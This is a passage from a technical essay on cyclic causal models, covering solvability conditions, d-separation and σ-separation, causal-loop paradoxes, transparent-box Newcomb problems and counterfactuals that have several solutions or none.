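A solution also contains less information than the equations. The acyclic model x1 = e1 + e2 + e3, x2 = e2 + e3, x3 = −e1 − e2 has the same solution as the feedback system, so passive observation could not distinguish them. Under do(x3 = 1), x1 and x2 do not change in the acyclic model, but the feedback system has no solution.

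### Simple models

Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables. Acyclic models are simple, and so are many cyclic ones. Suppose two masses sit in a row between walls at 0 and L, joined to each other and to the walls by three identical springs. At rest, each mass is halfway between its neighbours, so q1 = q2/2 and q2 = (q1 + L)/2. The positions depend on each other, and the only solution is q1 = L/3, q2 = 2L/3. Holding the second mass at c moves the first to c/2. Bongers and colleagues note that this kind of model is simple for any number of masses.

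A model with n variables has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, but it is enough to test each single variable and each subset whose variables can all reach one another along arrows inside the subset. In the feedback system, these are the three single variables, {x1, x2} and the full set.

Simple models stay simple under perfect interventions, marginalization and the twin construction used for counterfactuals. After a perfect intervention, some variables in any given subset may be constants, while the others keep their original equations. The original model is uniquely solvable with respect to those others, so they have exactly one solution once the constants are filled in. In the twin model, any subset splits into a part in the actual world and a part in the imagined one. The two parts share only exogenous values, so one can solve each separately. Every counterfactual about a perfect intervention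 therefore has a definite distribution in a simple model.

The feedback system is only just outside this class. If its first equation is replaced by x1 = a·x2 + e1, the determinant for {x1, x2} becomes 1 − a and all the others remain 1, so the model is simple for every a except 1. Without an intervention, x2 is e2 + e3 whatever a is. Under do(x3 = 1), x2 is (1 + e1 + e2)/(1 − a), which is 100·(1 + e1 + e2) when a = 0.99. A model can therefore be simple and still give predictions that are extremely sensitive to a coefficient that nobody could measure accurately enough. A coefficient of exactly 1 would be a coincidence in a linear model estimated from data, but an accurate prediction satisfies P = A, where the coefficient is 1 by definition.

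For nonlinear models, Saha and colleagues give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. A model is simple if, for all exogenous values, applying its equations once multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed κ < 1. When the variables outside a subset are held fixed, the equations for the subset still bring points closer together in this way, so on a suitable space they have exactly one solution by Banach's fixed-point theorem. Their household model, in which consumption and income affect each other with coefficients 0.5 and 0.4, meets the condition. The equations X = 2·Y and Y = X − 1 do not, although the matrix test shows that they form a simple model.

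The results above concern interventions that replace an equation with a constant. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on learning cyclic causal graphs from data, points out that soft interventions, which change an equation but keep its inputs, can take a model out of the class of simple models. Multiplying the right-hand side of the household's income equation by 5 raises its coefficient from 0.4 to 2. The loop then multiplies any change by 0.5 · 2 = 1, so the model is no longer simple. Saha and colleagues prove that shifting and scaling equations is safe for models that meet their condition, if no scale factor exceeds 1 in absolute value.

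### Effects that run against the arrows

In an acyclic model, intervening on a variable can change only the variables that its arrows lead to, directly or through others. Cyclic models can break this rule. The following version of an example from Bongers and colleagues uses only the values 0 and 1, with e decided by a coin toss:

- x1 = e
- x2 = 1 if x1 = x3, and x2 = 1 − x2 otherwise
- x3 = x3
- x4 = x3

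No value of x2 satisfies x2 = 1 − x2, so every solution must have x1 = x3. The only solution is x2 = 1 and x1 = x3 = x4 = e. x4 is 0 under do(x1 = 0) and 1 under do(x1 = 1). But x1 has an arrow only to x2, and x2 has an arrow to no other variable.

The equation for x3 allows either value, and the equation for x2 rules one out. An equation that has no solution for some inputs restricts its inputs, so influence passes from x1 to x3 against the arrow from x3 to x2. Bongers and colleagues credit this observation to a 2000 paper by R. M. Neal.

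They also prove that this cannot happen under a solvability condition. Let i and j be two variables, and let A be the set containing j and every variable with a directed path to j that avoids i. If the model is uniquely solvable with respect to A, and different settings of i give different distributions for j, then the graph has a directed path from i to j. The example fails the condition because x3 = x3 does not determine x3. Every simple model meets it, and so does every linear model in which do(xi = c) leaves exactly one solution.

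### Reading independence from the graph

Statisticians also use causal graphs to find out which variables are independent. The standard method for acyclic models is d-separation. Let C be the set of variables whose values we know. A variable on a path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows on the path point into it. A path is blocked if it contains a non-collider that is in C, or a collider that is not in C and does not lead to anything in C. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, counting paths that go against the direction of the arrows. In an acyclic model, d-separated variables are independent given C. In the smoking example, if cigarettes had no effect on cancer risk, smoking and risk would be independent among people known to have the same genes.

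The method fails for the model whose variables take the values 0 and 1. The only path from x1 to x4 goes through the collider x2, so the two variables are d-separated without conditioning on anything, yet they are always equal. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) also note in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* that d-separation can fail in models that have a unique solution and whose variables take finitely many values.

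It can also fail when the variables are continuous and every part of the model behaves well. Bongers and colleagues use this example, with standard normal exogenous values:

- x1 = e1
- x2 = e2
- x3 = x1·x4 + e3
- x4 = x2·x3 + e4

Every path from x1 to x2 passes through x3 and x4, and on each path one of them is a non-collider. Given x3 and x4, then, x1 and x2 are d-separated. To see that they are nevertheless dependent, write the joint density of the four variables. With φ for the normal density, it is

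φ(x1) · φ(x2) · φ(x3 − x1·x4) · φ(x4 − x2·x3) · |1 − x1·x2|.

The last factor, |1 − x1·x2|, comes from changing variables from e3 and e4 to x3 and x4. Given x3 and x4, each of the other factors involves only x1 or only x2, so x1 and x2 are dependent only because of this last factor.

Bongers and colleagues make a small slip in describing this model as simple. Under do(x1 = 2, x2 = 1/2), the last two equations require e3 + 2·e4 = 0, so there is almost surely no solution. Restricting e1 and e2 to values strictly between −1 and 1 makes the model simple, and the dependence remains.

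The density also suggests why linear models keep d-separation. Their version of the last factor is the determinant of I − B, which is a constant. Bongers and colleagues list three kinds of uniquely solvable model in which d-separation is valid:

- acyclic models;
- linear models with noise in every equation, if the exogenous values have a joint density;
- models with discrete values that are uniquely solvable with respect to every subset that contains all the variables leading into it.

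The last condition repairs a theorem by Judea Pearl and Rina Dechter to which Neal had found a counterexample.

For cyclic models in general, Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij developed σ-separation as a replacement for d-separation. It changes one rule, so that a known non-collider blocks a path only if it points, along the path, to a variable outside its own loop. Two variables belong to the same loop if each can be reached from the other along the arrows. On the path x1 → x3 → x4 ← x2, the known variable x3 does not block because it points to x4, which is in the same loop. Neither does x4, a known collider. Hence x1 and x2 are not σ-separated, which agrees with the density.

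The proof replaces the equations of each loop with their solution, so x3 becomes (x1·e4 + e3)/(1 − x1·x2) and x4 becomes (x2·e3 + e4)/(1 − x1·x2). The resulting model is acyclic and has the same distribution, so ordinary d-separation applies to it. σ-separation is the same criterion translated back to the original graph. The proof requires the model to be uniquely solvable with respect to each loop, including single variables. In the example with values 0 and 1, the equation x3 = x3 violates this requirement, and both d-separation and σ-separation fail.

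Even if every loop has a solution, variables that are unconnected in the graph can be correlated, because whatever selects among several solutions can create a correlation. In the model x1 = x1 and x2 = x2, for example, the graph does not connect the two variables, but setting both equal to the same coin toss satisfies the equations.

### Where the conditions are stronger than necessary

Several of these theorems, including the one on marginalization, give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. In the model x1 = e, x2 = x1, x3 = x2 and x4 = x4, the variables x2 and x4 do not have a unique solution because x4 can take any value, so the theorem does not cover marginalizing them out. But x4 influences nothing else, and the model x1 = e, x3 = x1 gives the right answers for x1 and x3. Bongers and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to relax some of their conditions.

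Ferradini and colleagues do not require unique solvability when variables take finitely many values. They cut the loops to obtain an acyclic model, keep only the cases in which the values on the two sides of each cut agree, and thereby assign a single distribution to any model that has a solution. Their criterion, p-separation, holds for all of these models. It is also complete: whenever it does not separate two sets of variables, some model with that graph makes them dependent. When Bongers and colleagues wrote, it was an open problem whether σ-separation is complete in a comparable sense.

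*Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) proves a σ-separation theorem for systems that change continuously under random noise, again by replacing each loop with its solution. The paper leaves open whether the stronger d-separation theorem also holds for them.

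## An agent that is shown an accurate prediction of its own choice

Newcomb's problem turns into a loop of equations if both boxes are transparent. The agent sees whether the million is there, so it knows the prediction before it chooses. Let P = 1 if the predictor expects the agent to take one box, in which case the million is there, and P = 0 if the predictor expects it to take both. Let A = 1 if the agent takes one box and A = 0 if it takes both. As before, the equations are P = A and A = f(P). With two things to see and two things to do, there are four response functions:

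- Always take one box. The only solution is P = A = 1, and the agent gets 1,000,000 dollars.
- Always take both boxes. The only solution is P = A = 0, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars.
- Copy the prediction, taking one box if the million is there and both if it is not. P = A = 1 and P = A = 0 are both solutions, so the equations do not settle which amount the agent gets.
- Defy the prediction, taking both boxes if the million is there and one box if it is not. There is no solution.

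Baumeler and Wolf (2015), in *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order*, consider the same four functions for someone who exchanges a single bit with the surrounding world. In their terms, copying leads to the causal-loop paradox and defying to the grandfather paradox.

### Too many solutions and too few

Physicists study loops like this because some solutions of Einstein's equations allow travel into the past. Baumeler and Tselentis (2020), in *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention*, give two examples. In the first, a robot travels back and dismantles its younger self, so it never makes the trip, and no history is consistent. In the second, someone wakes up to find a book containing the proof of a famous open problem, and later travels back to leave the book beside the bed. That history is consistent, but so is one in which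 the book contains a different proof. Baumeler and Tselentis prove that a world that permits either kind of loop must permit the other, as long as the agents in it can respond to what they see in any way they like, although many people find the second kind less troubling because it contains no contradiction.

Their setting has n agents. Agent k receives an input i_k and returns an output o_k = f_k(i_k). A function ω describes the rest of the world and computes all the inputs from all the outputs, so i = ω(o). A solution is a fixed point, i = ω(f(i)). Every loop has to pass through at least one agent. Otherwise the world could contain a contradictory loop that no agent touches, and there would be no solution no matter what the agents did.

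By Theorem 1, if every possible choice of response functions leaves at least one solution, or every choice leaves at most one, then every choice leaves exactly one. So if some choice leaves no solution, some other choice leaves several, and vice versa.

The main step is Lemma 1, which states that in a world free of either problem, no agent's input depends on its own output. The proof constructs a defiant agent and a copying one:

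1. Let every agent except agent k return a constant. Agent k's input then depends only on its own output. Call this dependence h.
2. Suppose h is not constant. Then there are outputs x and y with h(x) = a and h(y) = b, where a ≠ b.
3. Let agent k return y if it receives a, and x if it receives anything else. If it receives a, it returns y, so its input should have been b. If it receives anything else, it returns x, so its input should have been a. There is no solution.
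4. Let agent k instead return x if it receives a, and y if it receives anything else. Receiving a and returning x is consistent, because h(x) = a. Receiving b and returning y is also consistent, because h(y) = b. There are at least two solutions.

In the transparent-box problem h is the identity, so step 3 gives the defiant agent and step 4 the copying agent. If the predictor is always wrong instead, so that P = 1 − A, the results reverse, and the defiant agent has two solutions while the copying agent has none. *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent* (2025) works through the defiant agent's case.

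With only one agent, there are no others to hold constant, so Lemma 1 requires ω itself to be constant, which means that the prediction cannot depend on the action. Baumeler and Wolf also allow the world to respond at random, and require the probabilities of the possible inputs to add up to 1 for every response function. This rules out a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time about either action, because the sum is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 for an agent that does what is predicted and 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for an agent that does the opposite. The sums are 1 only if each prediction is equally likely whichever action the agent takes.

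Baumeler and Tselentis extend the one-agent result to n agents by absorbing the agents into the world one at a time. Agent k's input does not depend on its own output, so one can compute that output from the other agents' outputs and drop agent k from the equations without changing the number of solutions. Suppose every choice of response functions leaves at least one solution, and some choice leaves two. For that choice, absorbing all the agents but one gives a one-agent world with two solutions. But every response function of the last agent still leaves at least one solution, so its input is constant and there is only one solution, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that if every choice leaves at most one solution, every choice leaves exactly one.

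If each agent has finitely many inputs and outputs, there is also a counting proof, which is not in the paper. A combination of outputs o is a solution if each agent k returns o_k on the input ω_k(o). If agent k has m_k possible outputs, a fraction 1/m_k of its response functions do this, so o is a solution for a fraction 1/(m_1 · … · m_n) of all choices of response functions. There are m_1 · … · m_n combinations of outputs, so the average number of solutions per choice is 1, whatever ω is. If one choice has no solution, another must therefore have at least two. In the transparent-box problem, the four choices have 1, 1, 2 and 0 solutions.

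### Three agents in a harmless cycle

An agent's input cannot depend on its own output, but it can depend on the outputs of other agents. With two agents, at least one must receive a constant input, a known result that *Bell scenarios encode classical non-causality* (Leitherer, Simonov and colleagues, 2026) restates. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma therefore cannot both see accurate predictions of each other's choices if they are free to respond in any way.

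Three agents can all influence one another. Mateus Araújo and Adrien Feix found the standard example, and Baumeler and Wolf published it. Each agent receives and returns one bit:

- i1 = 1 if o3 = 1 and o2 = 0, and otherwise i1 = 0
- i2 = 1 if o1 = 1 and o3 = 0, and otherwise i2 = 0
- i3 = 1 if o2 = 1 and o1 = 0, and otherwise i3 = 0

Each agent has four response functions, so there are 4³ = 64 combinations, and all of them have exactly one solution.

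If agent 3 always returns 0, then i1 = 0 and i2 = o1, so one can compute agent 1's output first and then agent 2's. If agent 3 always returns 1, then i2 = 0 and i1 = 1 − o2, so one can compute agent 2's output first and then agent 1's. The rule is the same from each agent's position in the cycle, so one can compute the outputs in order whenever at least one agent always returns the same output, which covers 56 of the 64 combinations.

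In the other eight, every agent copies or defies. Any two of the conditions for an input of 1 contradict each other, so at most one input can be 1, which leaves four input patterns to try. The table gives the inputs that result when the agents respond to each pattern. A pattern is a solution if the resulting inputs are the same as the pattern itself.

| Agents 1, 2, 3 | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | Outputs in the solution |
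|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy, copy, copy | **000** | 010 | 001 | 100 | 000 |
| defy, defy, defy | **000** | 001 | 100 | 010 | 111 |
| defy, copy, copy | 010 | 000 | **010** | 100 | 110 |
| copy, defy, defy | 001 | 000 | 100 | **001** | 010 |

For example, if agent 1 defies and the others copy, the input pattern 010 produces the outputs 1, 1 and 0. Those outputs make i2 equal to 1 and the other inputs 0, so the pattern is consistent. The remaining four combinations are rotations of the last two rows.

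Three copying agents in an ordinary ring would have two solutions, all 0 and all 1, but here only all 0 is a solution. Baumeler and Wolf point out that the direction of influence depends on the majority. If most outputs are 0, each agent's output passes unchanged to the next agent, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. If most are 1, the outputs pass the other way and are inverted. So if all three agents returned 1, they would all receive 0, and copying agents that receive 0 return 0.

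*What makes a causal loop consistent?* (Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that does not refer to response functions. The test lists every combination of outputs with the inputs it produces and compares the entries in pairs. A pair passes if some agent receives the same input in both entries but returns different outputs. For example, the outputs 110 produce the inputs 010, and the outputs 011 produce 001. Agent 1 receives 0 in both entries but returns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the two entries cannot both be solutions for the same response functions. If every pair passes, every choice of response functions has at most one solution, and by Theorem 1 exactly one. Dourdent and colleagues also prove that every harmless rule passes the test.

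Such rules are rare. For three agents with one bit each, there are 4,096 rules in which no agent's input depends on its own output. Baumeler and Wolf find that 744 of these are harmless, and that every agent's input depends on the others in only 64 of the 744. The number of combinations above is also 64, but this is a coincidence.

*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) uses the three-agent rule as a joint policy for AI agents. In its game, each agent observes one random bit, and the team must produce a pattern that depends on all three bits. If the agents act in a definite order, one of them has to act on its own bit alone, and the team wins at most three quarters of the scoring rounds on average. A team connected by the three-agent rule wins all of them. Dourdent and colleagues leave open which physical mechanisms could realise such rules in general. The example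 is more ordinary with predictors, because anyone who has the code of all three agents can try the four input patterns in advance and show the agents the consistent one.

### Why setting constants is a weaker test

A perfect intervention do(A = a) corresponds to a constant response function and removes the arrow from the prediction to the action. A free response, like the soft interventions mentioned earlier, keeps the arrow but changes how the agent uses the prediction.

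Perfect interventions alone reveal no problem with the loop P = A, since do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) each leave exactly one solution. Problems appear when A depends on P. A model with a constant program is acyclic, so it is simple in the sense of Bongers and colleagues, and it stays simple under every perfect intervention. Replacing the constant program with one that copies or defies the prediction makes the model no longer simple.

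Specialists have missed this difference. In *Reversible time travel with freedom of choice*, Baumeler, Costa and colleagues (2017) state that a rule for three agents is harmless if and only if, whenever any one agent's output is held constant, influence between the other two runs in at most one direction. Dourdent and colleagues give a counterexample, the ring i1 = o3, i2 = o1, i3 = o2. Holding any output constant cuts the ring into a chain, so it passes the test. But if all three agents copy, all 0 and all 1 are both solutions, and if one of them defies instead, there is no solution, so the ring is not harmless. The test is necessary but not sufficient, which is why the eight combinations without a constant agent needed checking separately.

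The appropriate test depends on the question. A perfect intervention is enough to find out what happens if someone forces the agent's choice. Comparing agents that run different programs requires the model to have a solution for each program.

### When some programs are unavailable

Theorem 1 assumes that every response function is available. Baumeler and colleagues defend this assumption for physics by arguing that an experimenter in a small region of space should be able to do anything there that is possible elsewhere. The assumption is also natural for programs, because a program that can read a bit can invert it, and a program given the prediction does not need the resources to compute it.

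But a population of agents may contain only some of the possible programs, and then the equivalence can fail. If the available programs are the two constant ones and the copying one, the loop P = A always has a solution and sometimes has two. If they are the two constant ones and the defiant one, it has at most one solution and sometimes none. If they are only the constant ones, it has exactly one solution whatever ω is, because the programs fix all the outputs and ω then gives the inputs. The counting proof works whenever, for each input, the available programs are split evenly among the outputs. Adding the copying program to the constant ones upsets this balance, and adding the defiant one as well restores it.

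Billiard balls may be a physical case. Baumeler and Tselentis describe calculations in which a ball enters a wormhole and comes out in the past, where it can hit its younger self. Researchers always found at least one consistent path, and for some starting conditions infinitely many. If the balls could respond in every possible way, then by the theorem some set-up would have no consistent path. Either the researchers missed it, or colliding balls can respond in only some of those ways.

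An agent designer who excludes defiant programs therefore guarantees that an accurate prediction exists. But if the agent copies the prediction, excluding them does not determine which prediction the predictor will make.

### Predicting the response function

In the usual repair, the predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw a full box, instead of predicting its actual action. It puts the million in if the answer is "take one box". In symbols, P = f(1) and A = f(P). The papers on causal loops do not discuss this version, but its consequences follow directly. The prediction now depends on the program and not on the action, so there is no loop, and every response function has exactly one outcome. The predictor could equally work out what the agent would do if it saw an empty box, which gives P = f(0).

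| Response function | Accurate prediction of the action | Question about a full box | Question about an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Always both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Copying | 1,000,000 or 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Defiant | no solution | 0 | 1,001,000 |

The repair avoids the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. Baumeler and colleagues assume that the world responds only to what the agents return, not to what they would have returned for other inputs. A predictor that reads code breaks this assumption. Suppose it fills the box only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full. The agent that always takes one box and the defiant agent both end up taking one box, but the first finds the million and the second finds nothing.

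One drawback is that the contents of the box are no longer always a correct prediction of the action. The predictor correctly predicts that the defiant agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so it leaves the box empty. In the original problem, an empty box meant that the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes, but here the agent takes only one.

The choice of question is also arbitrary, since nothing in the description of an accurate predictor favours either one. That choice determines whether the copying agent gets 1,000,000 or 1,000, which the original equations left open, and whether defiance is the worst policy or the best. Whoever states the problem therefore has to specify the question.

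The predictor's accuracy also becomes harder to check. An agent that always takes both boxes never finds the million, so no record of its behaviour can show whether the predictor was right about what it would do with a full box. To predict that choice, the predictor needs the agent's code, or a simulation in which the agent sees a million that may not exist. If the predictor uses a simulation, a program receives the same input, "full", whether the box is real or simulated.

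The repair gives every program an outcome but does not settle what an agent should do. Once the agent sees the million, do(A = 0) leaves it there and adds 1,000 dollars, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory agrees, because the agent already knows what is in the box and its action gives no further evidence about it. But if the predictor decides whether to fill the box by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it full, an agent that follows this advice has f(1) = 0 and finds the box empty. The case for taking one box depends on comparing programs, which means intervening on f rather than on A.

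This assumes that the predictor can evaluate f. If the agent's program runs the predictor to decide what to do with a full box, then to find f(1) the predictor has to run the program, which in turn has to run the predictor.

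## Two copying agents and counterfactuals with no solution or several

Predicting an agent's response function instead of its action removes the loop, but this does not work when agents respond to each other's actions. The equations for a hypothetical situation may then have several solutions or none, and the proposed rules for handling these cases lead to different conclusions.

### A switch with three settings

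Two agents, A and B, can each act (1) or do nothing (0). The result is worth 3 if both act, 2 if exactly one acts and 0 if neither does. A switch S, currently set to "safe", determines how the agents choose.

| Setting | Equations | Solutions (A, B) | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | A = 1, B = 0 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| copy | A = B, B = A | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 or 3 |
| defy | A = B, B = 1 − A | none | no value |

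Someone wants to know what would happen at each setting and which setting is best. The rules below come from the literature, but the example and its calculations do not.

The most cautious rule is to reason only about simple models. Bongers and colleagues proved that in these models every counterfactual about a perfect intervention has a definite distribution. The switch model is not simple, because the equations for A and B have no unique solution when S is "copy" or "defy". A modeller who follows this rule has to delete both settings, which leaves nothing to compare with "safe".

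How many solutions a loop has also depends on the values its variables can take. Joseph Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) considers the loop X = Y and Y = −X, with possible values −1, 0 and 1. This loop has the single solution X = Y = 0, and it still has exactly one solution after any perfect intervention. If the two agents had a third, neutral option that defying left unchanged, "defy" would have a solution, but "copy" would have three solutions instead of two.

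### What holds in every solution

Under Halpern's rule, which covers all models, the statement [S ← copy]φ is true if φ holds in every solution of the equations after the intervention do(S = copy). The dual statement ⟨S ← copy⟩φ is true if φ holds in at least one solution. When the equations have exactly one solution, as with "safe", the two statements agree.

The copy loop is one of Halpern's examples. The statement [S ← copy](A = 0 or A = 1) is true, but [S ← copy](A = 0) and [S ← copy](A = 1) are both false. So it is false both that the agents would act if the switch were at "copy" and that they would do nothing, although they do one or the other in each solution. David Galles and Judea Pearl had earlier studied counterfactuals in a language that could not express the "or" in the first statement. Halpern shows that reasoning about models like this one requires a richer language.

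With "defy" there are no solutions, so every statement holds in all of them, including that the result would be worth 2 and that it would be worth 3. The dual statement ⟨S ← defy⟩φ is false for every φ, even one that is always true, so checking it with an always-true φ shows whether a solution exists.

The empty case matters when an agent uses such statements to choose. Suppose an agent picks the setting with the highest guaranteed worth, meaning the largest v for which [S ← s](worth ≥ v) is true. "Safe" guarantees 2 and "copy" guarantees 0. "Defy" guarantees every number, so the agent picks the one setting that has no outcome. If the agent uses the dual instead, it finds 2 for "safe", 3 for "copy" and nothing for "defy", so it picks "copy" because of a solution that may not come about. An agent that requires both a guarantee and the existence of a solution picks "safe". This is a reasonable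 policy for a cautious agent, but the designer has to add the existence requirement, because Halpern's definition of a counterfactual does not include it.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis instead evaluate a counterfactual by considering the possible worlds closest to the actual one in which the supposition is true. For the switch, closeness doesn't choose between the solutions (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the actual state (1, 0) differs from the first only in A's action and from the second only in B's.

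Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, proves that closest worlds cannot always reproduce the counterfactuals of a causal model, even when every intervention leaves exactly one solution. The three copying agents in the harmless cycle described earlier are an example. Forcing agent 1 to return 1 gives the outputs 110, forcing agent 2 to do so gives 011, and forcing agent 3 to do so gives 101. If each of these were the closest world in which the forced agent returns 1, then 011 would have to be closer than 110, since agent 2 returns 1 in both. By the same reasoning, 101 would have to be closer than 011, and 110 closer than 101, but no ordering satisfies all three conditions.

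### Weighting the solutions

To calculate an expected worth, an agent needs probabilities for the solutions. Ferradini and colleagues provide them for models whose variables take finitely many values. Let p(u) be the probability of the exogenous values u, and let N(u) be the number of solutions the equations have for u. The average number of solutions is

N̄ = Σ p(u) · N(u), summed over all u.

The probability of a combination of values x is

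Pr(x) = (1/N̄) · Σ p(u), summed over those u for which x is a solution.

If there is exactly one solution for every u, then N̄ = 1 and the formula reduces to the usual rule. "Copy" has two solutions and no randomness, so N̄ = 2 and each solution has probability 1/2. Its expected worth is therefore 1.5, which is less than the worth of "safe". For "defy", N̄ = 0 and the formula would divide by zero. Ferradini and colleagues call such a model inconsistent and leave its probabilities undefined.

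The equal split follows from how they cut a loop. They replace B in the equation for A with a guess R, set by a coin toss, and keep only the runs in which B equals R. With "copy", every run passes, half with (0, 0) and half with (1, 1). With "defy", B is always the opposite of R, so no run passes. With "safe", half the runs pass, all with (1, 0).

Guessing with a biased coin gives the same answer. The procedure must also leave the distribution of the copied variable unchanged when applied to an ordinary arrow outside any loop. If the guess is 0 nine times out of ten, this requires discarding eight of every nine matching zeros, which makes the two solutions equally likely again. Ferradini and colleagues prove that the result does not depend on the distribution of the guess or on where one cuts the loop.

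It does depend on how finely the modeller describes the outcomes, an objection the paper does not discuss. Suppose an agent acts by pulling a left or a right lever, and copying includes the choice of lever. "Copy" now has three solutions: neither agent acts, both pull left, or both pull right. Its expected worth becomes (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2, the same as "safe". With three levers it is 2.25, and "copy" is best. Nobody cares which lever is pulled, yet adding levers changes the ranking. Weighting the solutions equally is a consistent convention, but it is not evidence about what two copying agents would do.

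### A loop that changes the odds of its own cause

Suppose a fair coin u chooses between "copy" (u = 0) and "defy" (u = 1). One pair of equations covers both cases:

- x1 = x2
- x2 = x1 XOR u

XOR with 0 leaves a value unchanged, and XOR with 1 reverses it, so the model has two solutions when u = 0 and none when u = 1. Ferradini and colleagues use it as their example of an "averagely uniquely solvable" model, because the average number of solutions is N̄ = ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1.

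Their formula gives probability 1/2 to each of the two solutions with u = 0, which leaves none for u = 1. The loop therefore changes the distribution of its own cause, so that a fair coin feeding into it always comes up 0.

The formula weights each u by its number of solutions, so the effect is general. If a fair draw chose among the switch's three settings, "safe" would come up a third of the time, "copy" two thirds and "defy" never. In another example from the paper, two independent coins feed into a loop that has solutions only when the coins agree, so they always agree. If each coin would otherwise show 1 with probability 0.1, that probability falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.012. Ferradini and colleagues describe this as an effective post-selection, as if someone had discarded every case in which the loop had no solution.

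They also prove that the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes if and only if N̄ = 1. Acyclic models always have this property. In the coin example, x1 equals x2 with certainty, and x2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x1 is, so the product correctly gives each solution probability 1/2. However, the equation for x2 implies that x2 should differ from x1 half the time, and in the resulting distribution it never does.

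Whether this matters depends on what u represents. If u is only a way to write randomness into the equation for x2, and nobody can observe or influence it separately, the result is harmless. A loop-free model, in which x2 is a fair coin and x1 copies it, gives the same distribution for x1 and x2, both without intervention and after any perfect intervention on either variable. The rule is also appropriate when someone actually discards cases. If a log includes only the sessions in which two programs reached a consistent state, every session in the log will have u = 0, even though u was 1 in half of all sessions.

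The rule is not acceptable when u is an event with its own causes, such as a lottery draw. Suppose an agent buys a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance and arranges for two programs to copy each other if it wins and defy each other if it loses. The average number of solutions is two in a million, which is more than zero, so the probabilities are defined and the formula gives the ticket a winning probability of 1. In practice, the draw would be unaffected, and the two programs would almost certainly run forever, time out or act on a wrong prediction.

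Counterfactuals have a similar problem. Suppose the switch is actually at "safe" and the imagined world contains the XOR loop. Applying the rule to the twin model then gives u = 0 in both worlds, because they share their exogenous values. The probability of what actually happened would then depend on which counterfactual we ask about. Ferradini and colleagues' results cover only passive observation, and they list interventions as future work.

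One could instead apply the weights separately for each value of u and leave p(u) alone. The coin then stays fair, but half of the cases have no solution. Anyone who uses this version to make decisions has to decide separately how to value a loop with no solution, such as two programs that hang.

### Letting a process select the solution

If the equations describe where a process settles, the process can determine which solution occurs. Suppose the agents start in the "safe" state (1, 0), someone turns the switch, and the agents then keep revising their actions. The table shows what happens when they take turns and when they revise at the same time.

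| Who revises first | Copy | Defy |
|---|---|---|
| A | settles at (0, 0), worth 0 | cycles through all four states, averaging 1.75 |
| B | settles at (1, 1), worth 3 | cycles through all four states, averaging 1.75 |
| both at once | alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), worth 2 each time | cycles through all four states, averaging 1.75 |

"Copy" can therefore be worse than "safe", better or equally good, depending on the order in which the agents revise their actions, which the equations leave out. The agent that revises first gives way, because it copies what the other is already doing. When both revise at once, they keep swapping actions and never reach either of the loop's two solutions. "Defy" now has a definite result, an endless cycle. The average payoff over the cycle is a sensible measure of worth only if the agents earn something at each step.

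Halpern discusses this interpretation of the solutions as possible equilibria. Earlier work on deriving cyclic models from processes mostly assumed a single equilibrium. Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, drop this assumption. They show that, under certain convergence conditions, a single structural causal model can describe every equilibrium of a system of differential equations with random inputs, both before and after interventions. The model's solutions are then the possible equilibria, but which one the system reaches depends on where it starts.

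Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, conclude that structural causal models are not flexible enough to describe such systems completely. In one of their examples, an enzyme binds to a substance, converts it and is then free again. At equilibrium, enzyme molecules bind as fast as they come free. The equations for free and bound enzyme both express this same condition, just as both equations of the copy loop express A = B. But the total amount of enzyme never changes, so the initial amount determines which solution the reaction reaches. If equilibrium requires equal amounts of free and bound enzyme, a reaction that starts with 10 units of enzyme ends with 5 of each.

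Their alternative, the causal constraints model, can include conditions like this. Each constraint comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For instance, the constraint that total enzyme is conserved doesn't hold if someone keeps the amount of free enzyme at a chosen level by adding or removing it. A causal constraints model of the switch could include a constraint that says which agent gives way under "copy" and that doesn't apply when someone forces one agent's action.

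The extra information does not have to be a full description of the process. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) uses the example of a room and its thermometer. The equation "temperature = reading" does not show which quantity causes the other. If the modeller adds that the temperature comes from outside the system, this implies that the temperature causes the reading. Similarly, if B's action comes from outside the loop, A copies it and there is one solution for each action of B.

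A system that never settles can instead be described by its averages over time. Bongers and Mooij mention that the economist Franklin Fisher interpreted observations this way, and the table uses the same method to assign 1.75 to "defy". *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* also describes dynamic causal models that represent a system's long-run behaviour.

Selecting the solution that a process reaches is the most informative of these rules when there is a process to study. It does not help when each agent acts only once, because no agent revises its action. If the agents are programs, their computation can still provide a starting point. Two programs that simulate each other start with no values, and the least fixed point they reach leaves both actions undefined. Programs that sometimes stop and return a default answer can settle on one of the two solutions.

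### Recording outcomes without equations

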